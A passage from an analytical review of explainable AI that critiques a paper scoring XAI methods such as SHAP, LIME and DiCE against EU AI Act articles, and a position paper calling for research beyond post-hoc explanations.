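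Another weakness is that post-hoc analysis is so broad. LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and TCAV all produce their main result there, so the roles alone would not help explain why the first three give B different numbers, whereas Sarpong and Commey's five choices would. An analyst could record these choices as assumptions, but only after recognising that they matter.

### Scores for the EU's AI Act

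A compliance officer has the more practical question of which methods would help to meet a legal duty. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, from April 2026, tries to answer it with numerical scores. The paper draws on 30 surveys covering more than 100 algorithms, about 82% of which appeared in fewer than five of the surveys. It scores ten widely cited algorithms from this set from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability and the absence of false positives, which are features that the explanation names but the model doesn't use.

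They then read three sets of duties in the Act. Article 11 requires technical documentation, Articles 13 and 14 concern instructions and human oversight, and Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation. A property has a weight λ of 1 if an article requires it, 0.75 if it is preferable and 0.5 if it is partly required. A method gets a score only if it suits the article's scope and stage. LIME, for instance, explains single cases after the fact, so it gets no score for documenting the whole model in advance.

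For each group of properties, the formula is

Σ λ · (score / 5) / Σ λ

and the final score is the average over faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Under Article 86, SHAP gets 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, which makes 0.80. It also comes first for the other two sets of duties.

This would change the purpose of a classification from describing methods to ranking them for a given duty. The paper warns that a high score does not prove compliance. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the authors then revised every one. A method's score has meaning only relative to the scores of the other nine.

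The ranking is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. For Article 86, the published top three are SHAP, Anchors (which finds short if-then rules) at 0.68 and RuleSHAP (which uses Shapley values to build rules) at 0.67. Under the same formula, two other methods tie exactly with RuleSHAP: DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, and CEM, which looks for the smallest decisive set of present or absent features. If DiCE's stability score were 2 instead of 1, it would score 0.71 overall and rank second. The authors tested how sensitive their results were to the legal weights, but not to the scores they assigned.

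The paper gives SHAP perfect marks for faithfulness only when its Shapley values are exact. But even exact values can credit a feature that the model ignores, which is a false positive, if they use the conditional approach to absent features. The user has to choose how to handle absent features, and a single score per method doesn't reflect that choice.

The seven properties also don't measure whether the person affected understands the explanation or can use it, although Article 86 requires one that is "clear and meaningful". The ranking covers only explanations of black boxes, so a lender could not use it to judge whether replacing the network with a rule list would be the simpler way to comply.

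### The call to move beyond explainable AI

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want researchers to give up one of the classes. More than 40 researchers signed their position paper, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, in February 2026. They define explainable AI narrowly, as the attempt to win or adjust users' trust with post-hoc explanations, and attribute this aim to a research programme that the American defence agency DARPA began in 2016. Their criticism does not cover interpretable models or debugging tools.

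As part of their case, they cite research in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. In another study, 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure, and a biased AI system that came with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help them notice the bias, but the 9.1-point drop combines the harm done by the biased predictions with any effect of the explanations.

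Afroogh and colleagues also offer a logical argument extending Rudin's claim that explanations of a black box must be wrong. In this argument, M₁ is a black box and M₂ is the simpler model that explains it.

- If M₂ is complete and faithful, people can understand M₁ through it. M₁ is then no longer a black box, and the explanation is superfluous.
- If M₂ is incomplete or unfaithful, the relation between the two models is itself opaque. Explaining it takes a third model M₃, which needs a fourth, and so on without end.

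They compare this argument to Russell's paradox in set theory, but it does not end in a contradiction as Russell's does. A perfect explanation that makes a black box readable has succeeded. The infinite series does not follow either, because people can measure how far an explanation departs from the model without building another model. For example, the lender can state exactly which applicants get different decisions from the simple loan rule and the network. For a large network, nobody could map the explanation's errors this completely, but a sample of cases is enough to estimate how often they occur.

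Much of the critics' argument also depends on their definitions. They count a black box with a completely faithful explanation as interpretable, so the field they criticise contains only explanations that are unfaithful or whose faithfulness is unknown.

They propose four lines of work in place of explanations for users. In the first, which they call interactive AI, experts in each field would test a system's outputs and certify its performance. Philosophers and scientists would study what makes knowledge from AI valid, and designers would adapt systems to particular groups of users. Developers would continue to analyse models' internals, provided they did not present the results as facts about the world. Many post-hoc methods would still be used in this last line of work, so the main change would be that they serve developers instead of users.

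The strongest support for testing comes from medicine. Doctors have used acetaminophen safely for decades without fully understanding its mechanism, because trials showed that it works. Researchers running a trial can see whether patients recover, but a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Experts certifying a loan network would therefore lack outcome data for refusals, which are the decisions people contest.

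A study by Hoffman that Afroogh and colleagues cite is as much a reason to build better explanations as to stop building them. It found that, of seven kinds of explanation in 34 systems, those that let the user and the system adapt to each other helped understanding most, but developers used them least.

Certification would also not answer the Austrian customer's question, because a certificate that the credit assessment performs well on average does not show which personal data was used in a particular refusal.
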